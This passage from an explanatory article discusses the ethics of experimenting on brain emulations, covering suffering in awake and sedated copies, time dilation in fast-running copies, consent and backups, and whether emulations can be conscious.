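The awake copies are the most likely to suffer, because they are exposed to the smell without sedation. The researchers could use only a few of them, choose a mildly unpleasant smell, and stop as soon as the results are clear. They could also run the awake copies first. If those didn't learn, there would be no reason to expose the sedated ones.

Mistakes are worse when an emulation runs fast. If someone left a frightened copy running at a million times normal speed and noticed a minute later, the copy would have lived through almost two years.

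Live Science describes it as an open question whether a human emulation could rightly volunteer for very painful experiments, knowing that a backup would replace the suffering copy. The copy would remember agreeing, but it might want to withdraw once the experiment began, and under sedation it couldn't tell anyone. Emulated animals can't consent at all. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation's mental states, so an emulation would have to trust the experimenters to keep any promise to stop.

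All these harms assume that emulations can be conscious. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the particular biology of neurons. If it does, a sedated emulation could still keep a trace, avoid the tone and report nothing, but nobody would have suffered. The experiment could not show whether consciousness depends on that biology, because its measurements would be the same either way.
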